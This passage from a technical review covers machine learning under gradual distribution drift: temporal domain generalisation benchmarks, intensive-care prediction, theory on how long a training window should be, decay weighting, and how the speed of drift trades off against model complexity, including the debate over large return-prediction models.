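| TEA, true order | 62.45 | 95.95 |

When the time order is shuffled, TEA does about as well as DiWA on both datasets. On FMoW, the true order accounts for 1.60 of the 2.69 points by which TEA beats ERM, or about 60%. On Yearbook, it accounts for only 0.48 of 7.49 points, or about 6%, so most of the gain there probably comes from averaging, which reduces variance. The figures don't include a spread across seeds, so the 0.48-point difference could be due to chance.

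Shared locations could explain part of the FMoW result. The two newest source years come from the same portion of the original data as the first test year, so they may show some of the same places. A method that favours recent years would then benefit from similarity in place as well as in time.

The shuffled runs measure how much the correct time order helps when drift is gradual. Shuffling changes only the date information the method receives, and the test years still follow directly after the newest source year. Liu and colleagues present these runs as a simulation of abrupt change, but if the world really changed abruptly, all four scores might be lower.

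When drift is very regular, the order can matter much more. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) includes a toy task in which two crescent-shaped classes rotate a little in each period. When the methods started from the small language model DistilBERT, ERM mislabelled 18.5% of later examples, the model from the last period 12.7%, and the paper's time-aware method, LoTiC, 0.6%. TEA also uses the order but mislabelled 21.8%, probably because it only averages past models, which are all behind the target when the classes keep rotating. LoTiC also ranked first in nine of ten comparisons on real-world data.

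### Intensive-care records

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of domain generalisation on dated medical data. It used MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at a Boston hospital that gives dates only as three-year groups to protect patients' identities. Four hours after a patient's admission to intensive care, a neural network predicted four outcomes: death within a week, a stay of more than three further days, sepsis, and the need for invasive ventilation. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient with the outcome than to a random patient without it.

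Drift degraded sepsis prediction most. On patients from 2017–2019, a model trained on 2008–2010 data had an AUROC 0.090 lower than a model trained on 2017–2019 data. Guo and colleagues then trained models on data from 2008–2016, using ERM, IRM, CORAL, GroupDRO and two other methods that match distributions across year groups. On patients from 2017–2019, some alternatives performed significantly better than ERM and others significantly worse, but all the differences were small.

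How Guo and colleagues chose the settings helps to explain this. They compared settings on patients from 2014–2016, the training years closest to the target. This uses the time order, although the methods themselves ignore it. The settings selected this way tended to have invariance penalties too weak to affect training much, and stronger penalties brought no gain.

Newer data helped more. ERM trained on 2008–2016 had an AUROC up to 0.049 higher than ERM trained on 2008–2010 alone. Among 100 patients admitted in 2017–2019, about 11 would develop sepsis. The older model would miss five of them and raise 32 false alarms, while the updated model would miss three and raise 29. One of the matching methods, which also trained on 1,500 unlabelled patients from 2017–2019, would miss three and raise 28. The updated model had about three times as much training data as the older one, so part of its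 advantage may come from lower variance.

Yao and colleagues got less consistent results from the same database. On mortality, GroupDRO, IRM and CORAL had AUROCs 0.03 to 0.05 higher than ERM's, but on readmission their accuracy was 4 to 5 points lower. The mortality result is weak evidence, because ERM's AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.09 across three seeds. Guo and colleagues trained 20 networks for each comparison, so their finding of little difference is probably more reliable.

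Several of the same researchers later tested a different approach on records from Stanford's hospitals. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict the medical codes in a patient's record for the next day. They then froze the network and used its output as the input to simple classifiers trained on admissions from 2009–2012. On tasks where accuracy declined over time, the classifiers' AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for classifiers based on counts of codes. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features represent patients in a way that changes less over time. But for readmission within 30 days, AUROC fell more with the pretrained features, by 7.3% by 2017–2021, compared with 4.4% for the counts.

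## How much of the past to train on

In the intensive-care study, the updated model had more data than the old one, and the extra data were newer. Usually the newest data are already in use, so the only way to get more is to go further back, which involves the same trade-off as in the clinic's averages. Since the early 1990s, learning theorists have worked out how long a classifier's training window should be.

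### The best length for a window

Suppose examples arrive one at a time and the distribution can shift a little before each one. At the current step $T$, we take the latest $r$ examples and choose the model that gets the fewest wrong. The result depends on how flexible the models are and how fast the distribution shifts.

The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$, the largest number of points that the models in a class can label in every possible way using two labels. A cut-off on a line, with either side labelled positive, can label two points in all four ways. It cannot label the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative, so its VC dimension is 2. A linear classifier with nine inputs has a VC dimension of 10.

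For the speed of drift, let $D$ be the most by which any model's true error rate can change from one example to the next. Write $\mathrm{err}_T(h)$ for the true error rate of model $h$ now, $\overline{\mathrm{err}}_r(h)$ for its average true error rate over the last $r$ steps, and $\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_r(h)$ for the share of the last $r$ examples it gets wrong. Then

$$\big|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_r(h)-\mathrm{err}_T(h)\big| \;\le\; \underbrace{\big|\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_r(h)-\overline{\mathrm{err}}_r(h)\big|}_{\text{statistical error}} + \underbrace{\big|\overline{\mathrm{err}}_r(h)-\mathrm{err}_T(h)\big|}_{\text{drift error}} .$$

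The statistical error is of order $\sqrt{d/r}$ for all models in the class at once. The drift error is at most $rD$, because every example in the window is less than $r$ steps old. If their sum is at most $\epsilon$ for every model, the chosen model's true error rate is at most $2\epsilon$ above that of the best model in the class, because the chosen model's error rate on the window may be up to $\epsilon$ too low and the best model's up to $\epsilon$ too high.

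A longer window lowers the first term and raises the second. Setting $\sqrt{d/r} = rD$ gives

$$r = \left(\frac{d}{D^2}\right)^{1/3}, \qquad \text{error of order } (dD)^{1/3}.$$

With $d = 10$ and $D = 0.001$, the window is about 215 examples long and each term is about 0.215. If the drift is eight times faster, the window shrinks to a quarter of that length, about 54 examples, and each term doubles to 0.43. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the error scales but not what the error rate will be.

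The sum is close to its minimum when the two terms are equal. At $D = 0.001$, the terms are equal at 215 examples, where the sum is 0.43. The minimum is 0.41, at 136 examples. Larger errors in the window length matter more, especially when the window is too long. A window a quarter as long as the one with equal terms has a sum of 0.48, and one four times as long has a sum of 0.97.

Drift is often easier to think about per period. Suppose error rates can move by at most 0.1 per period and $d$ is still 10. With 125 examples per period, the balanced window is 250 examples, or two periods. With 1,000 per period it is one period, and with 8,000 it is half a period. Each of the two error terms falls from 0.2 to 0.1 and then to 0.05. When data arrive more often, the balanced window therefore contains more examples but covers less time.

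How much old data to use also depends on how drift is defined. Early work used the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Mohri and Muñoz Medina, in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, replaced it with the discrepancy, which counts a change only if it affects the error of some model in the class. In their example, the inputs move almost entirely from one tall rectangle to another, so the total variation distance is close to its maximum. But the rectangles differ only in vertical position, and the models use only the horizontal coordinate. If the labels also depend only on that coordinate, the discrepancy is zero and all the old data remain useful.

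### Lower bounds

Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved that an algorithm can stay within $\epsilon$ of the best model's error rate only if the drift per step, $D$, is at most of order $\epsilon^3/d$. No algorithm can therefore guarantee an excess error below the order of $(dD)^{1/3}$. The window achieves this order, so other ways of using old data can improve its guarantee by at most a constant factor. Ignoring constants, with $d = 10$, keeping the excess error to 0.1 requires a drift of no more than about 0.0001 per example, and keeping it to 0.05 requires one eighth of that.

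The lower bound covers every method, including weighting, averaging and extrapolation, but it describes the worst case. For each algorithm, some path of distributions within the drift limit leads to an error this large. Someone who knows more about the path may do better. Mohri and Muñoz Medina mention improved bounds by Freund and Mansour for drift at a constant rate, where past movement helps predict the next step.

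Cleaner labels also reduce the error. If some model in the class always gives the right label, the statistical error falls roughly as $d/r$ instead of $\sqrt{d/r}$. Balancing $d/r$ against $rD$ gives a window of $\sqrt{d/D}$ examples and an error of order $\sqrt{dD}$. In the example with $d = 10$ and $D = 0.001$, the window is 100 examples and each term is 0.1 instead of 0.215. *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) proves a matching limit for linear classifiers and for box-shaped regions, even for algorithms with unlimited computing power.

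*Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best achievable excess error can still be of order $\sqrt{dD}$, up to logarithmic factors, when some labels are wrong. This result assumes that a model in the class gives the correct labels and that each label is flipped at random with a probability safely below one half. The slower cube-root rate applies when the labels need not follow any model in the class.

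However, the method that reaches the better rate takes exponential time in general. Ma and colleagues also give a fast algorithm for linear classifiers. When every label has the same chance of being flipped, the algorithm's excess error is proportional to $D^{1/3}$, and they present evidence that no fast algorithm can improve on this. If drift were eight times slower, the fast algorithm's excess error would halve, while that of the exponential-time method would fall to about a third.

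### Choosing the window when the drift is unknown

All these windows depend on $D$, which nobody knows in practice. Estimating it directly is often impossible, because there may be only one example from the current distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose the window without it:

1. Start with a window of $r = 1$, the latest example.
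2. For every model in the class, compare its error rate on the latest $r$ examples with its error rate on the latest $2r$. Take the largest difference.
3. If sampling noise could explain this difference, double $r$ and go back to step 2. The allowance for noise shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{r}$.
4. If the difference exceeds the allowance, or the data run out, stop and train on the latest $r$ examples.

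Suppose the allowance is exactly $1/\sqrt{r}$. The windows of 256 and 512 examples differ by 0.05, which is within the allowance of 0.0625, so the window grows to 512. The windows of 512 and 1,024 differ by 0.09, which exceeds the allowance of 0.044, so the search stops at 512. The shorter window is the newer half of the longer one, so a difference of 0.09 means that some model's error rate differed by 0.18 between the newer and the older 512 examples.

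For many model classes, step 2 can be done with a single training run instead of a check of every model. This run uses all $2r$ examples, with the labels of the newer half reversed. If the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, the two halves contradict each other, and no model can label much more than 50% of the examples correctly. If it has changed, a model can fit both halves fairly well. The largest difference is 0.5 minus this model's error rate, so a difference of 0.09 corresponds to an error rate of 41%. A million examples take about 20 such runs.

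The search does not require knowing how far the current distribution is from past ones. As long as the two windows agree, the error that the older examples add is at most a constant multiple of the noise they remove. Once the windows disagree, some distribution in the longer window must differ noticeably from the current one, and every longer window also includes that distribution.

Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound for any window, apart from a very slowly growing term. It can also be much lower than the error of a fixed window based on a cautious guess. If we assume $D = 0.001$ but the distribution does not move at all, the fixed window still uses 215 examples and has a statistical error of 0.215. The adaptive window can grow to 100,000 examples if they are available, which reduces the statistical error to 0.01. The same happens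 if the distribution moves at every step but only back and forth, never getting far from where it is now.

The algorithm's weakness is its large noise allowance, which has to hold for the worst possible distribution. The allowance is at least $4\sqrt{d/r}$ if we set the unknown constant to 1. Two windows can never differ by more than 0.5, so with $d = 10$ the search cannot stop before 1,024 examples, nearly five times the balanced window for $D = 0.001$. Step 2 is also hard to do exactly for many model classes, but an approximation with a known error still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one.

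*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares each candidate training window with all shorter ones and keeps the longest that shows no significant shift. This helps detect slow drift, which may be too small to notice between two windows of similar length but clear between a long one and a short one.

### Giving old examples less weight

A window gives full weight to its oldest example and none to the one before it. The common alternative is exponential decay, where an example $k$ steps old has a weight proportional to $\alpha^k$, for some $\alpha$ just below 1.

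When the mean rises steadily, a decaying average with decay factor $\alpha$ has the same bias and variance as an equal average of the last $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ examples. The biases match because the data in both averages has the same average age, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ steps. With $\alpha = 0.99$, the equal average covers 199 examples, and the average age is 99 steps.

The best decay rate follows the same rule as the best window. *Finite-Cadence Refresh Equilibria for Streaming Prior-Anchored Ridge* (2026) derives it for a form of linear regression that updates as data arrive. If the rate of forgetting is $\omega = 1-\alpha$, the error is $c\,\omega/(2-\omega) + \nu^2/\omega^2$, where $c$ measures the noise and $\nu$ the speed of drift. For small $\omega$, the error is lowest at $\omega = (4\nu^2/c)^{1/3}$, so when drift is eight times faster, the best rate of forgetting is four times higher.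 *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) sets up the same trade-off for conversations, with bias proportional to the timescale of decay and sampling error inversely proportional to the square root of that timescale.

After a sudden break, decay adjusts faster than a window at first but takes longer to finish. One hundred examples after the break, old data makes up half of the 199-example window but has 37% of the total weight under decay. After 199 examples, the window contains no old data, while decay still gives it 14% of the weight.

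Jeong, Johari and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, ask when each way of weighting the periods is best. They treat drift as the sum of many small random changes that make some kinds of example more common and others rarer, with the distribution tending to return to a long-run average. If each period has so little data that sampling noise dominates, pooling all the data is best. If each period has a lot of data and each change fades at a constant rate, it is best to put most of the weight on the newest period and spread the rest evenly over the others. With ten periods and 80% of a change surviving each step, the newest period gets a weight of 0.82 and every other period gets 0.02.

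Exponential decay is best when each period also contains one-off disturbances. Even a large newest period is then partly untypical, and averaging it with earlier periods removes some of the disturbance. Jeong and colleagues mix all three kinds of weight and choose the proportions by cross-validation. They report that fine-tuning with these weights consistently improved the Wild-Time methods on Yearbook.

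### A decay rate for each example

Some examples age faster than others. A photograph of a mountain is about as useful after ten years as when it was new, while a photograph of a phone shop is not. Jain and Shenoy (2024), in *Instance-Conditional Timescales of Decay for Non-Stationary Learning*, therefore let the weight depend on the content of an example as well as its age:

$$\text{weight}(x, \text{age}) = \sum_{k=1}^{16} g_k(x)\, e^{-a_k \cdot \text{age}} .$$

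The rates $a_k$ are fixed and range from very slow to very fast decay. A small second network, the scorer, takes the example as input and sets the mixture $g_k(x)$. The two networks train together. The main model learns from the weighted examples, and the scorer then adjusts the weights in the direction that would reduce the main model's error on a small set of data from just after the training period. Each pass through the data takes 1.2 to 1.5 times as long as in ordinary training.

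Jain and Shenoy tested the method on 39 million dated photographs by predicting which of 712 regions each came from. They trained on about 54 months of data and tested on the last 60. Accuracy with ERM fell from 45.9% in the first test year to 41.0% in the fifth, while accuracy with learned decay fell from 49.1% to 47.2%. Two simpler versions were more accurate than ERM but less accurate than learned decay. Of these, a fixed mixture of decay rates beat a single rate for all examples.

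Some of the gain over ERM probably comes from the later data that guide the scorer. RHO-loss, which selects training examples using the same kind of data but without decay, scored 47.2% in the first year and 43.3% in the fifth. In the fifth year, learned decay was 6.2 points ahead of ERM and 3.9 points ahead of RHO-loss.

On the five Wild-Time datasets, learned decay beat ERM on later data by 2.7 to 3.6 points. It was the best method on all but Yearbook, where LISA, a data augmentation method, scored 83.7% against 82.8%. Accuracy on the training years also rose on every dataset, including by 1.8 points on FMoW. Reducing the weight of old data should not cause this rise, so the scorer may also give less weight to examples that are unhelpful at any age.

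### Estimating the current error without a window

*Adaptive Estimation and Learning under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Baby, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses wavelets, a tool from signal processing, to avoid choosing a window. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, splits a sequence into an overall mean and a series of differences between older and newer halves. For example, the mean of the four values 10, 12, 19 and 21 is 15.5. The mean of the newer pair is 4.5 higher, and the last value is 1 above that pair's mean, so the last value equals $15.5 + 4.5 + 1 = 21$.

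The method sets small differences to zero because they are probably noise. If it drops the 1 and keeps the 4.5, the estimate of the current value is about 20, the average of the last two values. The actual estimate would be somewhat lower because the method also shrinks the larger terms. If it dropped the 4.5 as well, the estimate would be the mean of all four values. How far back the average goes therefore depends on the data. More complex wavelets can also follow smooth trends, which an average over a window always lags behind.

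To train a classifier, Baby and colleagues apply this method to the sequence of each model's mistakes and choose the model with the lowest estimated current error. This takes one training run instead of one for every doubling of the window. The training objective also suits gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, unlike a series of yes-or-no decisions about the window. However, the guarantee is weaker than Mazzetto and Upfal's by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of examples.

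In simulations with 500 time steps, a wavelet suited to smooth trends had a mean squared error of 0.007 on an oscillating curve with little noise. The Haar wavelet had an error of 0.068 and the adaptive window 0.511. With five times as much noise, the window's error was still 0.508. Since its error hardly changed with the noise, it must be mostly bias, so the windows were probably far too long, as expected with such a wide allowance for noise. On a signal that jumped between two levels, with a lot of noise of unknown size, the adaptive window did better than both wavelets, with an error of 0.219 compared with 0.289 and 0.307.

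### Forecasts, seasons and regimes

Most of these results concern the current distribution, but a forecast is about a later one. Mohri and Muñoz Medina consider a target one step ahead, which adds $D$ to their bound. For a target $h$ steps ahead, the additional term is $hD$. If error rates can move by 0.1 per period, a forecast one period ahead may be off by a further 0.1, even with unlimited data. This term is the same for every window, so the window that minimizes the bound stays the same for a more distant target. With squared error, the best window can change, because the drift inside the window and the drift after it are added before squaring. This is why the clinic's best window became shorter for a more distant target.

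Real forecasts can show the opposite pattern. Chalvatzis (2026), in *Which Past Matters?*, trained the same neural network on 12 selections of past data to predict the returns of up to 1,000 US stocks, and compared the selections by the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns. For returns over the next 5 to 15 minutes, the best selection was six months of data, chosen with a preference for recent months. For 60 and 120 minutes, the best selections drew evenly on all the available months.

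This does not contradict the theory, because the time between training and testing was the same in every case and only the quantity to predict changed. Returns over two hours are noisier than returns over five minutes, which favours more data, and the patterns behind them may also change more slowly. The ranking is uncertain because the correlations were below 2%, and the correlation for an average of all 12 models at five minutes fell from 3.7% in the first half of 2025 to 0.3% in the second. Chalvatzis does not claim that recency itself caused the differences, since the selections also differed in other ways.

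The theory also assumes that examples are independent. Successive stock prices or hospital records often resemble each other, so 200 of them may contain much less information than 200 independent examples. In that case, the best window is longer than the formula suggests.

Windows and decay also rely on older data being less like current data, which is not true when conditions recur. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) includes a test in which models train on weather data from late spring 2023 and then predict July. More examples from the same weeks cannot make up for the lack of summer data. Data from the previous July would be over a year old but probably more useful. An adaptive window would not include them, because it extends back from June only to the first clear change, which might be the previous winter.

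The same test set-up includes flight delays, with training data from March to December 2020 and test data from 2024. At the end of 2020, a ten-month window would have contained only pandemic flights, and 2019 may well have been a better guide to 2024. Someone who suspects that earlier conditions will return can choose old data by similarity instead of age, for example by season or by the state of the market. But this requires guessing which conditions will hold when the model is in use, and the most recent data are not always enough to make that guess.

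## How the rate of drift changes the best model complexity

The windows in the last section suit a fixed class of models, but one can also choose the class. Fast drift favours a short training window, which contains few examples, and flexible models have high variance when trained on few examples. Simple models should therefore do better when drift is fast, and flexible models when it is slow.

Suppose that waits at the clinic also depend on the day of the week. The five weekday averages have a standard deviation of 2 minutes around the overall average, and all five rise by $v$ minutes per period. Each period, the clerk times 20 visits for each weekday, or 100 in total.

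The simple model uses one mean for all days. Its variance from a single period is 4, as before, but ignoring the weekday adds an average squared error of 4. The flexible model uses a separate mean for each weekday. It avoids that error, but each mean comes from only 20 visits, so its variance is 20. The table shows the best window for each model when five past periods are available.

| Speed $v$ | Simple model: best window | Error | Flexible model: best window | Error |
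|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 periods | 5.36 | 5 periods | 4.56 |
| 1 | 2 periods | 8.25 | 3 periods | 10.67 |
| 2 | 1 period | 12 | 2 periods | 19 |

The flexible model is better up to a speed of about 0.5 minutes per period, and the simple model is better above that. At the two higher speeds, the flexible model needs a longer window to control its variance, which gives it more bias from old data. Similarly, under the rule for classifiers in the last section, a class with eight times the VC dimension has a balanced window twice as long.

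### Three classifiers at three speeds of drift

Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*, tested this reasoning in an early systematic experiment. They hypothesized that faster drift calls for faster forgetting, and that faster forgetting calls for a model with lower variance.

They compared three classifiers that work by counting. Naive Bayes counts how often each attribute takes each value within a class, then multiplies these frequencies as if the attributes were independent. A1DE counts within each combination of a class and a value of one other attribute, then averages over the choices of that attribute. A2DE does the same with two other attributes. Each step makes the classifier more flexible but leaves fewer examples for estimating each frequency. With two classes and yes-or-no attributes,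 a window of 20 examples gives an average of 10 examples per frequency for naive Bayes, 5 for A1DE and 2.5 for A2DE.

The data were artificial streams of 5,000 steps with one example per step. Each example had 200 attributes, of which 100 were pure noise. The other 100 depended on the class, and nearly all also depended on one or both of the first two attributes. Every ten steps, the probabilities of half the attributes shifted by 0.05 under fast drift, 0.01 under medium drift and 0.0005 under slow drift. The class and the first two attributes never drifted.

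The classifiers predicted each example's class before learning from it. They forgot old examples using either a window of 20, 50 or 500 examples or one of three rates of exponential decay. The table shows each classifier's error rate, averaged over at least 100 runs, with its best window and with its best decay rate.

| Drift | Forgetting | Naive Bayes | A1DE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Window | 0.253 | 0.337 | 0.361 |
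| Fast | Decay | 0.186 | 0.283 | 0.408 |
| Medium | Window | 0.053 | 0.047 | 0.083 |
| Medium | Decay | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.063 |
| Slow | Window | 0.0289 | 0.0156 | 0.0151 |
| Slow | Decay | 0.0290 | 0.0153 | 0.0148 |

With both ways of forgetting, the best classifier was naive Bayes under fast drift, A1DE under medium drift and A2DE under slow drift. Under slow drift, A2DE was only slightly better than A1DE, but both made about half as many errors as naive Bayes. Zaidi and colleagues picked these three speeds from a wider range as clear cases. At a drift of 0.02, for example, it was less clear whether fast or medium forgetting was better.

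Under fast drift, naive Bayes did much better with decay than with a window. By the rule in the last section, the fastest decay rate, 0.15 per step, corresponds to a window of about 13 examples, so the shortest window, 20 examples, may still have been too long.

Contrary to the hypotheses, A1DE and A2DE did best with slower forgetting under fast drift. Zaidi and colleagues explain this by pointing to the attributes that never drifted. No window worked for the drifting attributes, because short windows contained too few examples for these flexible classifiers and long ones mixed examples from very different distributions. But a long window did give accurate frequencies for the class and the first two attributes, so the classifiers were in effect learning a stationary problem in which most attributes were noise.

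How long a model should retain past data therefore depends on both the overall speed of drift and which parts of the problem it can still learn. Zaidi and colleagues suggest developing learners that forget different attributes at different rates.

Zaidi and colleagues also ran the three classifiers on four real data streams. On three of the streams, the best combination of classifier and forgetting rate had a lower error than all 12 standard methods for drifting data. With windows, for example, A2DE's error was 11.2% on electricity data and 22.5% on sensor data, compared with 13.0% and 24.0% for the best standard method. This comparison favours the three classifiers, because they were tested with many settings and the standard methods were not tuned in the same way. Zaidi and colleagues do not recommend the classifiers for practical use, since users would still need a way to choose the settings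 as the speed of drift changes.

### A bound with three terms

In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi and colleagues derive a bound that covers the choice of model class and window together. Suppose we take the model in a class $\mathcal{F}$ with the lowest squared error on the last $k$ periods, which contain $B_k$ examples. Write $\mathrm{excess}_t(f)$ for the amount by which the expected squared error of a model $f$ in the current period $t$ exceeds that of the best possible prediction. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model $\hat f$ satisfies

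$$\mathrm{excess}_t(\hat f) \;\lesssim\; \underbrace{\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\mathrm{excess}_t(f)}_{\text{misspecification}} + \underbrace{M^2\Big(r_k(\mathcal{F})+\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{B_k}\Big)}_{\text{statistical uncertainty}} + \underbrace{M^2\max_{t-k\le\tau\le t-1}\mathrm{TV}(P_\tau,P_t)}_{\text{non-stationarity}} .$$

Here $M$ is the largest size that labels and predictions can have, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

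The misspecification term is the error that the best model in the class would still make with unlimited current data. In the clinic example, this term is 4 because the model ignores weekdays. A more flexible model class lowers the term, but changing the training window does not affect it.

The statistical uncertainty depends on $r_k(\mathcal{F})$, the local Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the near-best models in the class can fit random noise. This complexity is at most of order $d/B_k$ for linear models with $d$ inputs. It is larger for more flexible classes and often shrinks more slowly as the number of examples grows.

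The last term is the largest total variation distance between the current distribution and that of any period in the window. A single unusual period can therefore determine its value, even if the others closely resemble the present. The distance covers changes in both inputs and labels. In an appendix, Capponi and colleagues derive a refined bound that separates the two.

They also prove that if every past distribution may lie up to a distance $V$ from the current one, no method can guarantee an error below the order of the same three terms, with $V$ as the third.

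A simple case shows where the error of order $V$ comes from. Suppose 10% of inputs have had the label 0 in every past period, and their label is now either still 0 or has changed to 1. The past data are the same in both cases, so a method must make the same prediction in both. The safest prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 on these inputs and 0.025 on average over all inputs. More past data cannot reduce this error, and the average doubles if the change may affect 20% of inputs.

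### A linear model against a flexible one

Capponi and colleagues apply the bound to a problem with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and one example per step. The average label is

$$c_t\,x + \gamma\sin(2\pi x),$$

where the slope $c_t$ changes by $\eta$ at each step and $\gamma$ sets the size of a fixed wave. A linear model can follow the slope but not the wave, so its misspecification is of order $\gamma^2$. Its statistical uncertainty is of order $1/k$. The alternative is a kernel class, a set of smooth curves that includes both the slope and the wave. It has no misspecification, but its uncertainty is of order $k^{-2/3}$. With 1,000 examples and constants set to 1, the uncertainty is 0.001 for the linear model and 0.01 for the kernel class.

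The non-stationarity term is of order $k\eta$ for both the linear model and the kernel class. Balancing it against the uncertainty gives the linear model a window of $\eta^{-1/2}$ steps and an error of order $\gamma^2+\eta^{1/2}$, and gives the kernel class a window of $\eta^{-3/5}$ steps and an error of order $\eta^{2/5}$. The table uses $\gamma = 0.2$ and sets all constants to 1.

| Drift $\eta$ | Linear: window | Error | Kernel: window | Error |
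|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 316 | 0.043 | 1,000 | 0.010 |
| 0.001 | 32 | 0.072 | 63 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.140 | 16 | 0.158 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.356 | 4 | 0.398 |

When drift is very slow, the kernel class has less than a quarter of the linear model's error, because nearly all of the linear model's error comes from failing to fit the wave. Above a drift of about 0.0023, the linear model has the lower error. The kernel class is best for drift up to the order of $\gamma^5$, so halving the height of the wave would lower this threshold by a factor of about 32.

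The window also has to suit the rate of drift. If someone kept the kernel class's 1,000-step window when drift rose from 0.00001 to 0.001, the non-stationarity term alone would be 1, about 16 times the error with a window suited to the new rate.

These figures are probably too pessimistic for steady drift. The third term in the bound grows in proportion to the distance between distributions, which is right for the worst case. But when a slope or a mean moves steadily, the squared bias grows with the square of the change, as it did in the clinic. If we replace $k\eta$ with $(k\eta)^2$ in the example, both windows become longer, and the linear model becomes the better one at a drift of about 0.0045 instead of 0.0023. The ranking at both ends of the table stays the same.

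### Industry returns in three recessions

Capponi and colleagues also compared simple and flexible models on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios, with training data starting in September 1987. For each month from 1990 to 2016, they fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, to the last 64 months of data. They also fitted two random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. One forest used the last 64 months and the other all past data.

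During the three recessions in this period, which began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, ridge regression predicted returns better than the forest trained on all past data in over half of the industries. In some years, including 1994, 1996 and 2003, the forest also did better with the shorter window of 64 months than with the full history in at least half of the industries.

Ridge regression and the full-history forest differ in both model and training window, so either could explain the result for recessions. The first recession is an exception because, until the end of 1992, a 64-month window covered all the available data, so both forests had the same training data in 1990 and 1991. Any advantage of ridge regression in those years should therefore come from the simpler model. By 2001 the full history was more than 13 years long, so the effects of model and window can no longer be separated. Three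 recessions are also a small sample, and the 17 industries went through each of them together, so they do not provide 17 independent tests.

### The case for very large models

Other researchers appear to have reached the opposite conclusion. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, prove that simple models severely understate how predictable returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. In the slides for his talk *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) advises analysts to use as many parameters as they can compute.

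The argument depends on how variance changes as a linear model gains parameters. Variance first rises, becoming extreme when the model has as many parameters as observations. At that point, only one set of coefficients fits the training data exactly, noise included, and its values are often huge. With still more parameters, many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly, and "ridgeless" regression uses the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. This sum can be smaller when there are more parameters, so variance falls again. The model also approximates the true relation better as parameters are added.

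To fit a single training observation with a return of 10 and every input equal to 1, a model with one input needs a coefficient of 10, while a model with 100 inputs can use coefficients of 0.1 each. If each input in the next observation is randomly 1 or −1, the prediction has a standard deviation of 10 in the small model and only 1 in the large one. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but the large model's predictions are usually much closer to zero.

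Kelly and colleagues tested this on monthly US stock market returns from 1926 to 2020. They turned 15 predictors, such as the dividend-price ratio and past inflation, into up to 12,000 random Fourier features. Each feature is the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the predictors. They trained each model on only the previous 12 months, so the largest had 1,000 parameters per observation. With the largest models, an investor who bought more of the market when the forecast was higher would have had an annual Sharpe ratio (average excess return divided by its standard deviation) of about 0.4. As the theory predicts, the volatility of this strategy was extreme at 12 features and fell again with more.

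In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou report the same pattern beyond US shares, in international shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates. The abstract of an earlier version of *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* attributes the gains largely to predicting recessions, but Capponi and colleagues found that the simple model performed better in those periods.

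These results are consistent with the idea that small samples favour low variance, because the number of parameters can be a poor measure of variance. Kelly and colleagues train on only the most recent year of data, and their largest models have lower variance than models with a few dozen parameters.

### What the large models learn in 12 months

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that the large model learns almost nothing from its 12 months of data. When parameters outnumber observations, the forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window. The weights depend only on the predictors, and a month gets more weight the more its predictors resemble the current ones. With thousands of random Fourier features, the similarity between two months is close to

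$$\exp\!\big(-2\,\lVert x_t-x_{t-j}\rVert^2\big),$$

where $x_t$ contains the 15 original predictors for the current month and $x_{t-j}$ those of $j$ months earlier. The similarity is 0.61 at a distance of 0.5, 0.14 at a distance of 1, and 0.01 at a distance of 1.5.

Most of the predictors change slowly, so the most similar months are usually the most recent. The forecast is then high after a few good months, which makes the strategy a form of momentum trading. When the predictors become volatile, the distances grow and all the weights shrink, so the strategy moves out of the market. This often happens before recessions, which would explain its apparent ability to predict them.

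Nagel tested this explanation in three ways. First, he built a simple strategy that gives linearly declining weights to the last 12 returns and divides them by the volatility of the predictors. Its positions were similar to the large model's, and it performed about as well. Second, he altered the returns so that good months tended to precede bad ones. The large model still took momentum positions and lost money. Third, he removed most of the predictive information from the predictors but kept their persistence and volatility, and the large model earned almost the same abnormal returns as before.

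The second test is the strongest evidence against the large model having learned the pattern in its training data, because a model that had learned it would have reversed its bets. In the terms used for the clinic, the large model is close to a fixed weighted average of recent periods, which has low variance but a bias that depends on whether momentum continues.

In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Malamud and Kelly (2025) argue that their critics' objections have little bearing on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity and examine how complex models learn from small samples.

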